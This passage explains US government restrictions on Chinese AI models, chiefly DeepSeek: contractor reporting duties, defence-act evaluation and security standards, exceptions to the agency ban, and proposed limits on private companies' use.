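A model's origin can also be hard to check. Under the order on DeepSeek, many contractors must find out whether any product they supply to civilian agencies, or use in that work, was built on DeepSeek's models. They must report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). But a software company might not disclose which model its product is built on. Cursor didn't when it launched Composer 2.

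American law already combines restrictions based on origin with evaluation of individual models. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) explains that the defence act containing the ban on DeepSeek also orders the Pentagon to write guidelines for evaluating any model it considers using. The guidelines must include performance standards and requirements for documenting how the developer built the model. Another provision calls for security standards covering tampering, poisoned training data and incident reporting. These standards also apply to American models, so they could identify careless developers that a rule about origin would miss.

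The act's definition of foreign companies also allows for a company's circumstances to matter more than its nationality. It covers companies under "unmitigated" foreign ownership, control or influence, which implies that a company can limit a foreign government's influence over it. But a company based in China meets the definition whatever it does.

The order on DeepSeek is slightly more flexible. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), an agency can ask for an exception if it explains why it needs the product and how it would reduce the risks, and the department must review the order every year. New test results could in principle count in such a review, though they would be more relevant to the security flaws than to Chinese law, which DeepSeek can't change.

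In July, Cooper (2026) reported in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* that the government also wanted to limit private companies' use of Chinese models. Espionage is still a concern for a company that sends trade secrets to a server in China. It is a much smaller concern for a furniture maker that runs a downloaded model on its own computers to answer customers' questions. Banning that use would need a different justification. If the justification were the risk of accidents, the government would have to show that the Chinese model fails more often than the American one the furniture maker would use instead.
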